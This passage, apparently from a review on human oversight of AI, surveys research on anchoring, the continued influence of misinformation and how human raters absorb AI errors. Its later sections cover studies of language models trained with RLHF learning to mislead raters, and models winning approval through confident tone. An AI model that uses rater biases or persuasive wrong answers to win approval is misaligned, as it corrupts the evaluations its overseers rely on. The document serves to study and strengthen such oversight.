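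Few people hold a firm belief about African membership of the United Nations, so most of the participants were probably naive on the question. Their errors still leaned in a predictable direction. If a company shows all its raters the same suggested score before they give their own, even raters with no opinion will err in the same direction.

Unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, an AI's suggested score usually carries some information, so a rater who moves towards it may be reasoning well. To find harmful anchoring, researchers need cases where they know the suggestion is wrong.

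### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Belief persistence occurs when a belief, or its influence, survives after its basis has been discredited. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, demonstrated it with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. Participants tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity, and the researchers told them they had done well or badly. The researchers had fixed these results at random beforehand, and later explained this thoroughly. Participants understood and accepted the explanation, but the invented results still influenced how they rated their ability and how well they expected to do next time.

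In the experiment with undergraduates, observers who watched the test and overheard the explanation also kept much of their first impression of the participant's ability. An overseer is in a similar position, because they watch a system perform and judge how good it is. A rater who learns that an AI's impressive test score was a clerical error may still trust the AI more than if they had never seen the score.

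One proposed explanation is that people think up reasons for a result, such as being good with people, and those reasons still seem sound after they learn the result was false. A fuller debriefing, in which Ross and colleagues also discussed belief persistence itself, worked better and generally removed participants' false impressions of themselves. In a later dissertation, Miketta notes that most debriefings only retract the false information, and reports after-effects of false feedback that lasted a day or longer despite a debriefing.

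### Reasoning from a retracted claim

People can also remember that a claim was false and still use it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, gave 64 undergraduates a booklet of 13 short messages about a warehouse fire. Two groups read in the fifth message that a closet had contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. One of these groups read a correction in the next message, which said the closet had been empty. The other read the correction six messages later. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty.

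After a ten-minute distraction, everyone answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions. The table gives the average number of responses per person.

| Type of response | Never told of the paint | Corrected at once | Corrected later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the paint or gas as if it had been there | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Fits a fire caused by careless storage | 1.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
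| Uses another explanation, such as stored stationery | 5.4 | 2.9 | 3.3 |

Everyone who read the late correction recalled it, as did 91% of those who read the immediate one. Excluding the few who forgot it did not change the results. Asking raters whether they remember a correction is therefore a poor way to check whether they have stopped relying on the error.

The immediate correction worked no better than the late one. Researchers had suspected that people draw conclusions from a claim before the correction arrives and then fail to revise them all. But people who read the correction on the very next page had little time to draw conclusions, and the details that the paint could explain came after the correction. They must have gone back to the discredited claim when they needed a cause. Johnson and Seifert's 1994 paper, which named the effect, found the same pattern and also found that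 offering a different cause for the fire reduced the effect.

### How much influence remains

Researchers often report the size of an effect like this as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. One of the 1994 experiments had a *d* of 1.52, which is very large. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It’s false*, repeated it online with 44 French speakers. Participants distributed ten points among four possible answers to each of six questions. People who had read the retracted claim gave it 21.7 of the 60 points on average, while those who had never read it gave it 15.8. The *d* was 0.69, less than half the original.

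Some of the effect may come from hearing a claim rather than from having believed it. Laurent and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Connor Desai and Reimers in which the comparison group read only a correction that named the paint and the cylinders. That group mentioned them as often as the people who had first read about them as fact. A company that circulates a list of debunked claims could therefore lead raters like Ruth, who had never heard the claims, to think of some of them.

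Misinformation can still influence people after it is corrected, but the average effect across experiments is small. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. It found a correlation of only 0.05 in size, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.1, which was barely statistically significant. The warehouse fire experiment therefore helps explain how the effect works, but does not show how large it typically is.

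Individual studies vary widely around that average. In *Enhancing misinformation correction* (2024), misinformation moved the average opinion of 876 people from a neutral 4.08 to 4.82, and a retraction brought it back only to 4.62, leaving nearly three quarters of the shift. *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) tested whether a retracted accusation continues to damage a person's reputation. The accusation had a strong effect before its retraction, but afterward a small effect remained in one of the three experiments and none in the other two.

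Researchers also disagree about whether corrections work for misinformation about scientific claims, which matter for many AI evaluations. An earlier meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracin found that attempts to debunk scientific misinformation did not succeed on average. Butler and colleagues objected that corrections are effective and that the null result needed another explanation. Chan and Albarracin (2025) answered the objection in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. The dispute shows how much an average can depend on which studies researchers combine.

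### Why a correction leaves traces

Psychologists have two main explanations for continued influence, and both could be partly right. On the retrieval-failure account, people store the claim and the correction side by side. The claim comes to mind automatically, while recalling the correction takes effort and sometimes fails. On the model-updating account, people build a mental picture of what happened and do not fully revise it when the claim is corrected. In the warehouse story, removing the paint would leave the fire without a cause, so people keep believing the paint was involved.

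Several findings support the model-updating account. In another experiment by Johnson and Seifert, people reused discredited information when it supplied a cause, but not when the text mentioned the same content in passing. This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 result, where a mention in the correction seemed to be enough for people to reuse the information. However, that correction placed the paint and gas in the closet where the fire started, so readers may well have seen them as a possible cause.

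*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Schaper and Bayen, 2026) tested the model-updating account more directly. Its 435 participants read a news report about the closure of a waterworks. A journalist or a blogger blamed a company for the pollution, and another journalist or blogger then retracted the accusation. Some participants learned each speaker's identity just before the statement, and others only afterwards. Participants reported their understanding of the events after the accusation and again after the retraction.

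When participants knew the source in advance, a credible accuser made the accusation more influential and a credible retractor made the retraction more effective. Participants' understanding after the retraction statistically accounted for all of the effect of the accuser's credibility and part of the effect of the retractor's. When participants learned the source only afterwards, its credibility made no difference. A pure retrieval account predicts that it should still have mattered, because participants knew the source by the time they gave their final judgements. Hey and colleagues also found some effects that model-updating alone could not explain.

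If this carries over to AI evaluation, a warning that a model is unreliable should come before raters read its output. A warning at the end of the task would reach them after they had built the model's claims into their understanding.

### When people correct confident errors more readily

The Bayesian arithmetic implies that confident errors are the hardest to correct, and Li and Wagner found the same in their fact-check experiments. Quiz experiments often show the opposite. People answer general-knowledge questions, rate their confidence in each answer, see the correct answers and then retake the quiz. They are more likely to fix the errors they were confident about than the ones they were unsure about. Brady Butterfield and Janet Metcalfe named this the hypercorrection effect in 2001.

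One explanation is that people who were sure of an answer are surprised to learn that it was wrong, so they pay more attention. Another is that people tend to feel confident about subjects they know well, so they may already have half known the right answer. In 2011, Andrew Butler, Lisa Fazio and Elizabeth Marsh reported that the effect lasted at least a week, but that people who had forgotten the correct answer were prone to go back to their confident error.

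The quizzes differ from the fact-checks and the warehouse fire story in ways that could explain the conflicting results. Quiz participants who answer wrongly are given the right answer to replace their own, whereas the correction in the warehouse story retracts a cause of the fire without giving another. Participants also have no reason to distrust the answer key, and few have a personal stake in an answer such as Sydney being the capital of Australia. Political fact-checks come from journalists whom some readers distrust, and they may contradict something those readers want to be true.

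*How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018), a broader review of corrections, supports this reading. It combined 65 studies to measure how far corrections reduce belief in misinformation, but not how much influence remains compared with never having heard it. The overall correlation was 0.35, a moderate effect. It was 0.27 for health, 0.18 for marketing and 0.15 for politics. It was also much higher for misinformation invented for experiments (0.48) than for misinformation that circulates in the real world (0.14). Corrections that appealed to coherence worked best, at 0.55.

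Daniel's belief about vaccines has features of both situations. It is a plain factual claim, so a trusted answer key might surprise him into learning the truth. But he got it from a magazine rather than an experimenter, and he may use it to explain other things. If he thinks children run a temperature after a vaccination because their immune systems are overloaded, a good correction would also include the fact that a mild fever is a normal immune response.

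Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections also work better when they fit the audience's worldview and when they come from the source of the error. They work less well if the source seemed credible, if people had encountered the claim several times, or if time passed before the correction. The finding about delay differs from Johnson and Seifert's, but their late correction was still part of the same short booklet. All three of these conditions apply to a rater who reads an error in thirty drafts from a respected model and hears about it at the end of the month.

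### Copying the errors of a biased AI

The errors in all these experiments came from people, documents or chance. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) studied the effect of errors from an AI that is usually right. Participants classified images of tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease. Each image contained 2,500 cells in two colours, and the rule was to go by the more common colour. Participants practised the rule first and could not continue until they had learned it.

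Some participants saw a recommendation from a fictitious AI above each image. In the first two experiments, the AI was right on 50 of the 60 images. It was wrong on all ten images with one particular mixture of cells, 40% of one colour and 60% of the other. None of these images appeared in the first ten trials, so participants had time to see that the AI was useful.

In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, the assisted group misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten critical images, compared with 0.7 for people who worked alone. The second and third experiments recruited 199 and 197 people online and added a second phase. The table shows how often they misclassified the critical images.

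| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then alone | 35% with AI | 18% alone |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% alone | 5% alone |
| Experiment 3: AI, then alone | 37% with AI | 33% alone |
| Experiment 3: alone, then AI | 7% alone | 37% with AI |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its errors when they worked without it. In the third experiment, they saw an explicit on-screen notice that the AI was off, and their error rate still did not fall significantly. Working alone first did not protect people from the AI's errors either, as their error rate on the critical images rose from 7% to 37% once the AI began to advise them.

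The errors were specific to the AI's blind spot. People misclassified no more than 4% of the images with the two colours in the reverse proportion in any condition, though these images, which the AI labelled correctly, should have been just as hard to judge. The bias also spread to images that the AI had never labelled. Both later experiments included five images with equal numbers of each colour, which have no right answer. In the second experiment, people who had worked with the AI classified an average of 2.9 of these in the direction of its bias, against 2.2 in the other group. In the third, the figures were 3.7 and 2.7.

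Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People may need time to regain full attention after relying on an AI, or they may have learned a new rule from its answers. The results for equal-colour images support the second explanation, because inattention alone would not shift answers in a consistent direction. Participants also differed widely. In the first phase of the second experiment, the standard deviation was 39 percentage points around a mean of 35%, so some participants probably copied the AI nearly every time while many others rarely did.

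Noticing the AI's mistakes was not enough to prevent this. In the second experiment, 58% of the assisted group said they had detected errors in its advice, as did 81% of participants in the third. People who trusted the AI more made more errors in the first two experiments, but not in the third. Vicente and Matute went on to test warnings in 2026.

These participants knew the rule and could apply it, so in the terms used for overseers they began as neither naive nor misinformed. The AI made them less accurate even though it gave no arguments.

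### Small biases that grow between people and AI

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed a bias from people to an AI and back to other people. They tested 1,401 participants across all their experiments. In the main experiment, 50 people saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

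The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on the participants' 5,000 answers. The model classified 65% of new sets as more sad, a bias of 15 percentage points, compared with 3 in the participants' answers. The same model trained on correct labels was 96% accurate and had almost no bias.

Noise in the labels caused the amplification. When the researchers switched 3% of the correct labels towards "more sad", the model reproduced a bias of 3 points. When they used random labels with the same 3-point lean, the model called every set more sad. Nothing in the images predicts a random label, so a model scores highest by always giving the slightly more common answer. Human answers, which were right 63% of the time, fell between these two cases.

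Rating errors don't cancel out when they lean the same way. If raters mostly guess but slightly favour the cautious-sounding draft, a model trained on their choices could learn to choose caution almost every time. Reward models predict preferences rather than classify images, but a chatbot trained to satisfy those preferences has a similar incentive to sound cautious.

A new group of 50 people then did the face task with the biased AI as a partner. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. When the AI disagreed, they switched 33% of the time. Their first answers also became biased. Before working with the AI, they had called 49.9% of the sets more sad. While they worked with it, that share averaged 56.3%, rising from 50.7% in the first block of 50 trials to 61.4% in the sixth.

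People with human partners showed no such change. They called 50.6% of the sets more sad beforehand and 51.5% during the interaction, a difference that could easily be chance. However, the human partners were less biased than the AI (about 55% against 65%), so part of the contrast reflects the partners' answers rather than whether they were human or AI.

A further experiment separated the effect of bias from that of inaccuracy. Its 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots on a screen were travelling right, and worked in turn with an accurate, a biased and a noisy algorithm. The biased algorithm's estimates were about 25 percentage points too high. The noisy one made errors of the same average size, but in both directions. Participants' own estimates, which they gave before seeing the algorithm's, were 0.6 points too high at baseline and 2.7 points too high with the biased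 algorithm. The noisy algorithm produced no significant bias. People who worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks ended up with an average bias of 5 points, about a fifth of the algorithm's.

Learning from a partner can also help people. With the accurate algorithm, participants' average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. They said afterwards that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but Glickman and Sharot measured equal influence from both. A rater's claim to have ignored a bad suggestion is therefore weak evidence that they did.

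### What people have heard about an AI

An overseer may also hold a false belief about the system itself, for example by greatly overestimating its accuracy. Such a belief could distort their judgement on every topic the system discusses. It can come from news coverage, advertising or a line in the instructions, before the overseer has seen any output.

Glickman and Sharot tested the effect of a one-line description by switching the labels on the partners in the face task. One group of 50 people worked with the AI but believed it was another participant, and another group of 50 worked with human answers that they believed came from an AI.

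| Source of the answers | Description given | Switched when the partner disagreed | Rise in "more sad" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Human | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| Human | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| Human | Human | 11.3% | 0.9 points |

Describing the partner as an AI or a human had a large effect on whether people switched to its answer. They switched about 32% of the time when they thought the partner was an AI, whether or not it was. The same human answers were nearly three times as persuasive when labelled as an AI's. The gradual change in people's own judgement depended on both the description and the answers, and the AI's answers still biased people who thought a human had given them.

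This preference for the AI may have been reasonable. Participants had read that the algorithm was trained for the task, and if they thought it judged faces better than a stranger would, they were right to learn from it. But they were wrong about its quality, and the experiment gave them no way to check it.

Descriptions of an AI's motives can have a similar effect. In 2023 Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues had people talk with a mental-health chatbot after reading that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or none. People who had read that it was caring rated the same chatbot as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. A company that tells its raters a model is safe and helpful might raise the model's scores on the qualities the company wants to measure.

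People can absorb a bias from AI output that they see only in passing, as they would in the media. Glickman and Sharot used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the pictures showed white men. Before and after seeing these pictures for 1.5 seconds at a time, participants chose which of six people of different races and sexes was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose white men 32% of the time before and 38% after. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the rate went from 28% to 27%. Participants knew that the pictures were AI-generated, but this did not prevent the change.

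### From lay participants to trained raters

The volunteers in these experiments were mostly students and people recruited online. Vicente and Matute invented a disease so that prior expertise could not matter, and the face and dot tasks required none. The results therefore describe how people treat advice on a task they have just learned, which is closer to a rater's first days with new guidelines than to an experienced doctor checking medical answers.

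Experts, like lay people, seem to be influenced by bad advice while they are receiving it. Vicente and Matute describe a 2022 study by Adam and colleagues in which a biased algorithm strongly influenced how both groups responded to mental-health emergencies, while people without the algorithm showed no bias. In another study they cite, clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately with wrong recommendations than with no advice. Vicente and Matute knew of no earlier work on whether such errors continue after the advice stops, so their evidence for lasting errors comes only from lay people.

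Paid work differs from these experiments in other ways, and it is hard to say whether the differences would strengthen or weaken the effects. Raters may know more about the subject and have a supervisor who checks their work. They also judge far more items, and Glickman and Sharot's participants became more biased the longer they worked with the AI. Nobody in that experiment did more than 300 trials with the AI, so the results can't show where the increase would stop. Money alone is unlikely to solve the problem, since participants in the face and dot tasks could earn a bonus for good performance.

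The experiments with AI also measured people's judgements during exposure or immediately after it. Glickman and Sharot leave open whether the bias lasts. A rater who copies an assistant's errors might recover within a few days, or might train a colleague before recovering.

It is also unclear whether participants who copied the AI became misinformed in the strict sense, because Vicente and Matute did not record how confident people were in each classification. Some may have come to believe that the critical images were positive, while others may have fallen into a habit they would have dropped if questioned. Slower work or less AI assistance might correct a habit, but a false belief calls for an explanation. The AIs in these tasks gave only an answer, a number or a picture. A modern chatbot can also defend a wrong answer at length, and these experiments don't measure how such a defense affects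 people.

A company could test its own raters with a similar design. It would withdraw the AI assistant for one batch of items with known answers and compare the raters' errors with the assistant's earlier ones. It would also need to test raters who had never used the assistant, because some items are difficult for everybody. If only the raters who had used the assistant failed on the items it used to get wrong, they probably learned those errors from it.

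## Experiments with people who rate AI outputs

Several research teams have run experiments in which people labelled text, checked a model's answers or judged its code. These tasks are closer to what AI companies ask their raters to do than tasks involving faces, dots or invented diseases. Most of the participants started out naive. The experiments show what such people rely on when they don't know the answer, and how often that leads them to believe something false.

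### Seeing the model's labels first

Labelling is slow, and one way to speed it up is to have a language model label first and ask people to review its work. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how this affects the labels. They recruited 410 people online, most of whom labelled quotes from a set of 200, taken from group conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination held in New York in 2022. Five people read each quote and decided which of 20 labels applied, such as "not wanting to get the virus". A label counted as the group's decision if at least three of the five chose it.

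One group worked alone. Three others saw the labels GPT-4 had suggested for the same quote, either as a line of text, as a line that named AI as the source, or as options already highlighted on the form. The researchers measured what share of GPT-4's labels the people had also applied, and repeated the calculation with stricter rules for what counted as a group decision.

| Annotators who had to agree | Overlap with GPT-4, working alone | Overlap after seeing its suggestions |
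|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of presenting the suggestions. Unanimous agreement was highest, at 38%, when options were highlighted. Suggestions from a second model, Llama 3.1, had a similar but weaker effect, with an overlap of 65% under the three-of-five rule.

This matters because developers use human labels to test models. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises a model for missing labels and for adding unwarranted ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 when measured against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions as text, although its own labels were the same both times. Llama's score rose in the same way, from 0.44 to 0.79, and GPT-4's score on one label, about trust in community organisations, rose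 from 0.28 to 0.82. A company that published the higher scores would partly be reporting how well the model agreed with its own suggestions.

GPT-4's suggestions could also change a study's conclusions. People working alone found only 4 quotes in which someone based a vaccination decision on data. With the suggestions, the count rose to 19, making data one of the more common motives in the conversations instead of the rarest.

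None of this proves that the assisted labels were worse. The task was subjective, and annotators showed only low to medium agreement with each other in a preliminary test. People considering 20 labels will also forget a few, so some suggestions may have reminded them of labels they would have accepted anyway. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with the people who worked alone. Both models may have detected things that people missed, or they may share an interpretation of the labels that people don't. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. Experts who knew the communities might have been able to, but the annotators were ordinary online workers.

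Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the shift. Annotators with suggestions took longer per quote than those without, though they spent part of the extra time answering a question about how useful the suggestions were. They did no worse on check questions that had a fairly clear answer. They also felt more confident in their work and thought they understood the community better.

These raters were naive overseers who adopted the model's view and became more confident in it. The task was subjective, so it can't show whether they also became misinformed. On a factual question, the same influence would produce false beliefs whenever the model was wrong. Those beliefs would be hard to spot, because raters who see the same suggestion also agree with each other more.

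### Judging a model that is usually right

Raters often know a model's reputation even when they aren't shown suggested labels. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how people check answers from a model they know is usually correct. Their study is part of research on scalable oversight, the search for ways people can reliably check AI systems that have more knowledge than they do.

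All the questions had two possible answers and came from fields that few participants knew: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and Lojban, an artificial language. The model's first answer was right exactly 75% of the time, so a person who always accepted it would score 75%.

In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions. They gave a probability for each answer, discussed the question with the model for as long as they liked, and then gave a new probability. They could not look anything up. The instructions taught them tactics such as resetting the conversation and asking again to see whether the model contradicted itself. Half of the participants also read two arguments that the model had written, one for each answer.

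Participants got 55% of answers right at first, barely above chance, and 71% after talking with the model. This was a large improvement, but still significantly below the 75% they would have reached by accepting every answer the model gave. On average, the conversations multiplied their odds on the model's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong. Participants could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but questioning the model still typically made them more confident in its wrong answers.

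Overall accuracy doesn't show how often participants corrected the model's mistakes, though. Each participant faced one question on which the model's first answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 ended up with the right one. Somebody who always deferred would have corrected none of them. But participants also failed to give the right answer on about 100 questions where the model had been right. Always deferring would therefore give a company a higher score, but it would not help the company find the model's mistakes.

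The researchers read all 72 of those conversations. In 20, the model had switched to supporting the correct answer. In 40, the participant had noticed the model contradicting itself, worked out the right answer from separate pieces of information, or both. The rest were mostly slips and lucky guesses. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would not work on a model that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

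Reading arguments for both sides made people less ready to follow the model. Their odds on the model's answer rose by a factor of about 2.9, compared with 5 for people who had not read the arguments. Those who read the arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, but the planned tests showed no benefit.

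### When research makes a wrong answer more convincing

The second study gave participants more time than the first and let them consult outside sources, which the first had not. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom after trying them out on a shorter version of the task. Each worked through 48 questions over several weeks, was paid $17.50 per question, and spent about 20 minutes on each one searching the web without chatbots. Participants gave a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer, another after reading it, and a third after their research. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

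Those who saw only the answer were right 74% of the time, and those who also received the list were right 73% of the time. A separate group of ten people, who searched the web without seeing GPT-4's answer, also scored 73%. So seeing the model's answer did not noticeably improve people's accuracy over 20 minutes of research alone, and no group did better than the model's own 75%. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, and the researchers did not assign them at random. Still, the two best of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers.

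More worryingly, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than they had been just after reading it, even when the answer was wrong. The same was true of a later batch of participants who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The research did help people tell right answers from wrong ones, since, as in the first study, they moved towards wrong answers less than towards right ones.

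Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They suggest that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims, whether or not it settled the question. One of their examples shows how easily this could happen. Participants had to pick the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options differed by one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4's answer explained the whole sentence piece by piece, and two of the six questions on its list were about phrases that appeared in both options. A participant who looked up those phrases would find that the model had translated them correctly, which is reassuring but isn't evidence about which option is correct.

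That may also be why the list did not help. Experts in each field judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert. Among the first 67 participants, those who received the list did slightly worse than those who didn't (72% against 74%). The difference disappeared in the second batch, which had clearer instructions and the bonus.

I would not put all of the rise in confidence down to bias, however tempting the label is.

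Participants who know nothing about surgery or contract law may search competently and still find pages that fit the wrong answer, because the questions were hard enough that GPT-4 got them wrong. Telling the two explanations apart would require a larger group of people who research the same questions without knowing the model's answer.

Either way, this is the clearest case so far of naive raters becoming misinformed during an evaluation. They began close to 50%, read a false answer, and grew surer of it as they worked. Their general belief that the model was right three times out of four was true, and 75% was a sensible level of trust on a question they knew nothing about. They went wrong when they used that trust to interpret what they found next.

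### An earlier success that may not last

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues had reported more encouraging results. In their study, people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. The researchers suggested that clever questioning had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that participants who got a question right had sent fewer messages, which suggests a different explanation. On a test of factual knowledge, participants who got a question right had sent 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. In a second set of data, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

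A person working with a model could outscore the model alone without evaluating any of its arguments, by answering the questions they know and accepting the model's answers to the rest. Suppose the person knows 30% of the answers, and the model is right on 70% of all questions, including 70% of those the person doesn't know. Together they would score 30% plus 70% of the remaining 70%, or 79%. The gain comes entirely from things the person knows and the model doesn't, so it shrinks as models learn more.

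The message counts are only indirect evidence for this. People probably send more messages about harder questions whatever their strategy, and they get harder questions wrong more often. On a second task, which tested reading comprehension, the number of messages had no clear relationship with accuracy. The reanalysis therefore gives a reason to doubt the earlier explanation but does not replace it. If the reanalysis is right, the successful raters in 2022 already knew the answers to the questions where they added something, so they were neither naive nor misinformed on those questions.

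In the published version of their paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) caution that their disappointing results apply only to the simple methods they tested and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

### Trusting a confident tone

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how much the tone of an answer affects people's judgement of its facts. The models are now old, but the experiment still clearly shows how raters who don't know whether an answer is true use surface cues such as tone.

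The researchers asked several models to write product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers then marked each text for several kinds of error, including factual ones. The researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 texts themselves to estimate the true error rates. The figures below leave out texts in which the model refused to answer.

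| Tone of the text | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers marked a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers counted the most. The cautious texts may have had fewer errors simply because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

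The percentages in the researchers' column are uncertain because they checked only 300 texts across five styles, or about 60 texts at most per percentage, and they acknowledge that their own ratings were not strictly unbiased. But the crowdworkers' column alone shows the problem. Crowdworkers marked errors in cautious texts about three times as often as in assertive ones, which could be accurate only if telling the models to sound confident made them much more truthful.

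Crowdworkers could have checked the facts, since their instructions told them to use Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for examining a pair of texts for seven kinds of error, and the typical worker made more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair. A rater working that quickly is naive for lack of time, even though the information is easy to find online.

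The study also suggests that a rater's overall impression of an answer can affect judgements that should be separate. The researchers sometimes paired a question with an answer to a different question. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also rated them as less factual, even though the mismatch does not make a statement less true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people decide early whether an answer is good and then judge the details accordingly.

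Ratings of overall quality, which developers train on, also correlated with ratings of assertiveness (0.68), and factual errors lowered the quality scores much less than refusals did. The correlation doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, since good answers may also sound more assertive. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of quality, but the researchers treat this as preliminary evidence because the models differed in other ways too.

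The crowdworkers in the study lacked information rather than holding false beliefs. Nobody had told them anything untrue about sloe gin or the other subjects, and nothing suggests that they held firm opinions on those subjects. Yet their errors tended to favor whatever sounded confident, so hiring more raters would not cancel the errors out.

Later work suggests that many recorded preferences are not firmly held. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) studied choice blindness, in which people accept as their own a choice they never made. Human annotators often failed to notice when their preference had been swapped for the opposite one. A misinformed rater such as Daniel ought to notice if the record showed him choosing the draft he thought harmful. Ruth might well miss a swap, and might even explain why she preferred the draft she had not chosen. A rater's explanation of a label is therefore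 poor evidence that the rater held any particular belief when choosing.

### Does training teach models to mislead raters?

If raters reward confident or persuasive answers, a model trained on their ratings could learn to be persuasive instead of correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that this happened. Many people have cited the result, but a later team found serious problems with how the models were trained.

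The study used two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a short program to solve a problem. The researchers trained models on both tasks and then asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training, without telling them which was which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on their own tests.

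The reading model was trained in two separate runs, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. The programming model was rewarded if its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This rule was meant to imitate human raters, who in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

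| Training run | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was hardly any more likely to be correct. The 58.5% error rate is higher than the 50% expected from tossing a coin, so a lack of information alone doesn't explain it.

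Wen and colleagues also looked at how training had changed the outputs. On the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence, chose misleading quotations, and kept their arguments consistent, whereas the untrained models sometimes started out defending one answer and ended up defending the other. On the programming task, the trained model wrote code that was hard to follow, so raters relied on their own tests, and its faulty programs often passed them all. Raters were still making an effort, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds against 540).

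This appears to be another case of naive raters becoming misinformed. Three minutes is too short to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) carefully, so the raters depended on the model's argument. After the model's training, more of them were 100% certain that a wrong answer was right. On the programming task, the increase was mostly among raters who were 75% certain. Wen and colleagues warn against reading these figures as true probabilities, because the payment scheme discouraged people from answering "50%".

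### What the critics found

To build on this work, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, first repeated the training on the reading task with Chatbot Arena rewards. They initially got the same result, but then noticed that their trained models chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

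The cause was in the code, which cut each passage to its first few hundred tokens before giving it to the model. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the model in training usually could not work out the right answer. The reward model could not have identified it either, because it received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the passage. It could reward little besides how plausible the argument sounded.

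Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, which required a newer model, Llama 3.1, that could handle longer texts. They also had the model reason before it answered instead of afterwards, and rewrote the instructions to the reward model. With these changes, training raised the share of correct answers from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. The effect that the first paper had reported disappeared.

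To see which change mattered, they cut the passages again and kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which confirms that the missing text had stopped the model from learning. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, as it had originally. So the original pattern depended on the older model, the prompts, or both, even when the reward model lacked that text.

The original team replied in the version of the critique posted online in December 2025. They said the flaws in the reward model were deliberate, because a reward model without the passage was meant to represent people who rate long texts and often have no time to check the source. They added that cutting off long inputs is common in training software, and that they had never instructed, trained or rewarded a model to deceive people. Chandna and colleagues had already objected that the paper did not mention these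 choices and presented its setup as standard practice.

The reply would partly justify a different experiment. Some overseers can't see the relevant facts, and Lang and colleagues' theory predicts trouble when an AI has information they lack. But the theory concerns a model that can tell what is true and is rewarded for hiding it, and in this experiment the model usually couldn't tell either. The reward model also exaggerates the weakness it was supposed to represent, because a rater who has three minutes with a passage can still catch some errors, while a reward model without the passage can catch none.

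### What is left of the result

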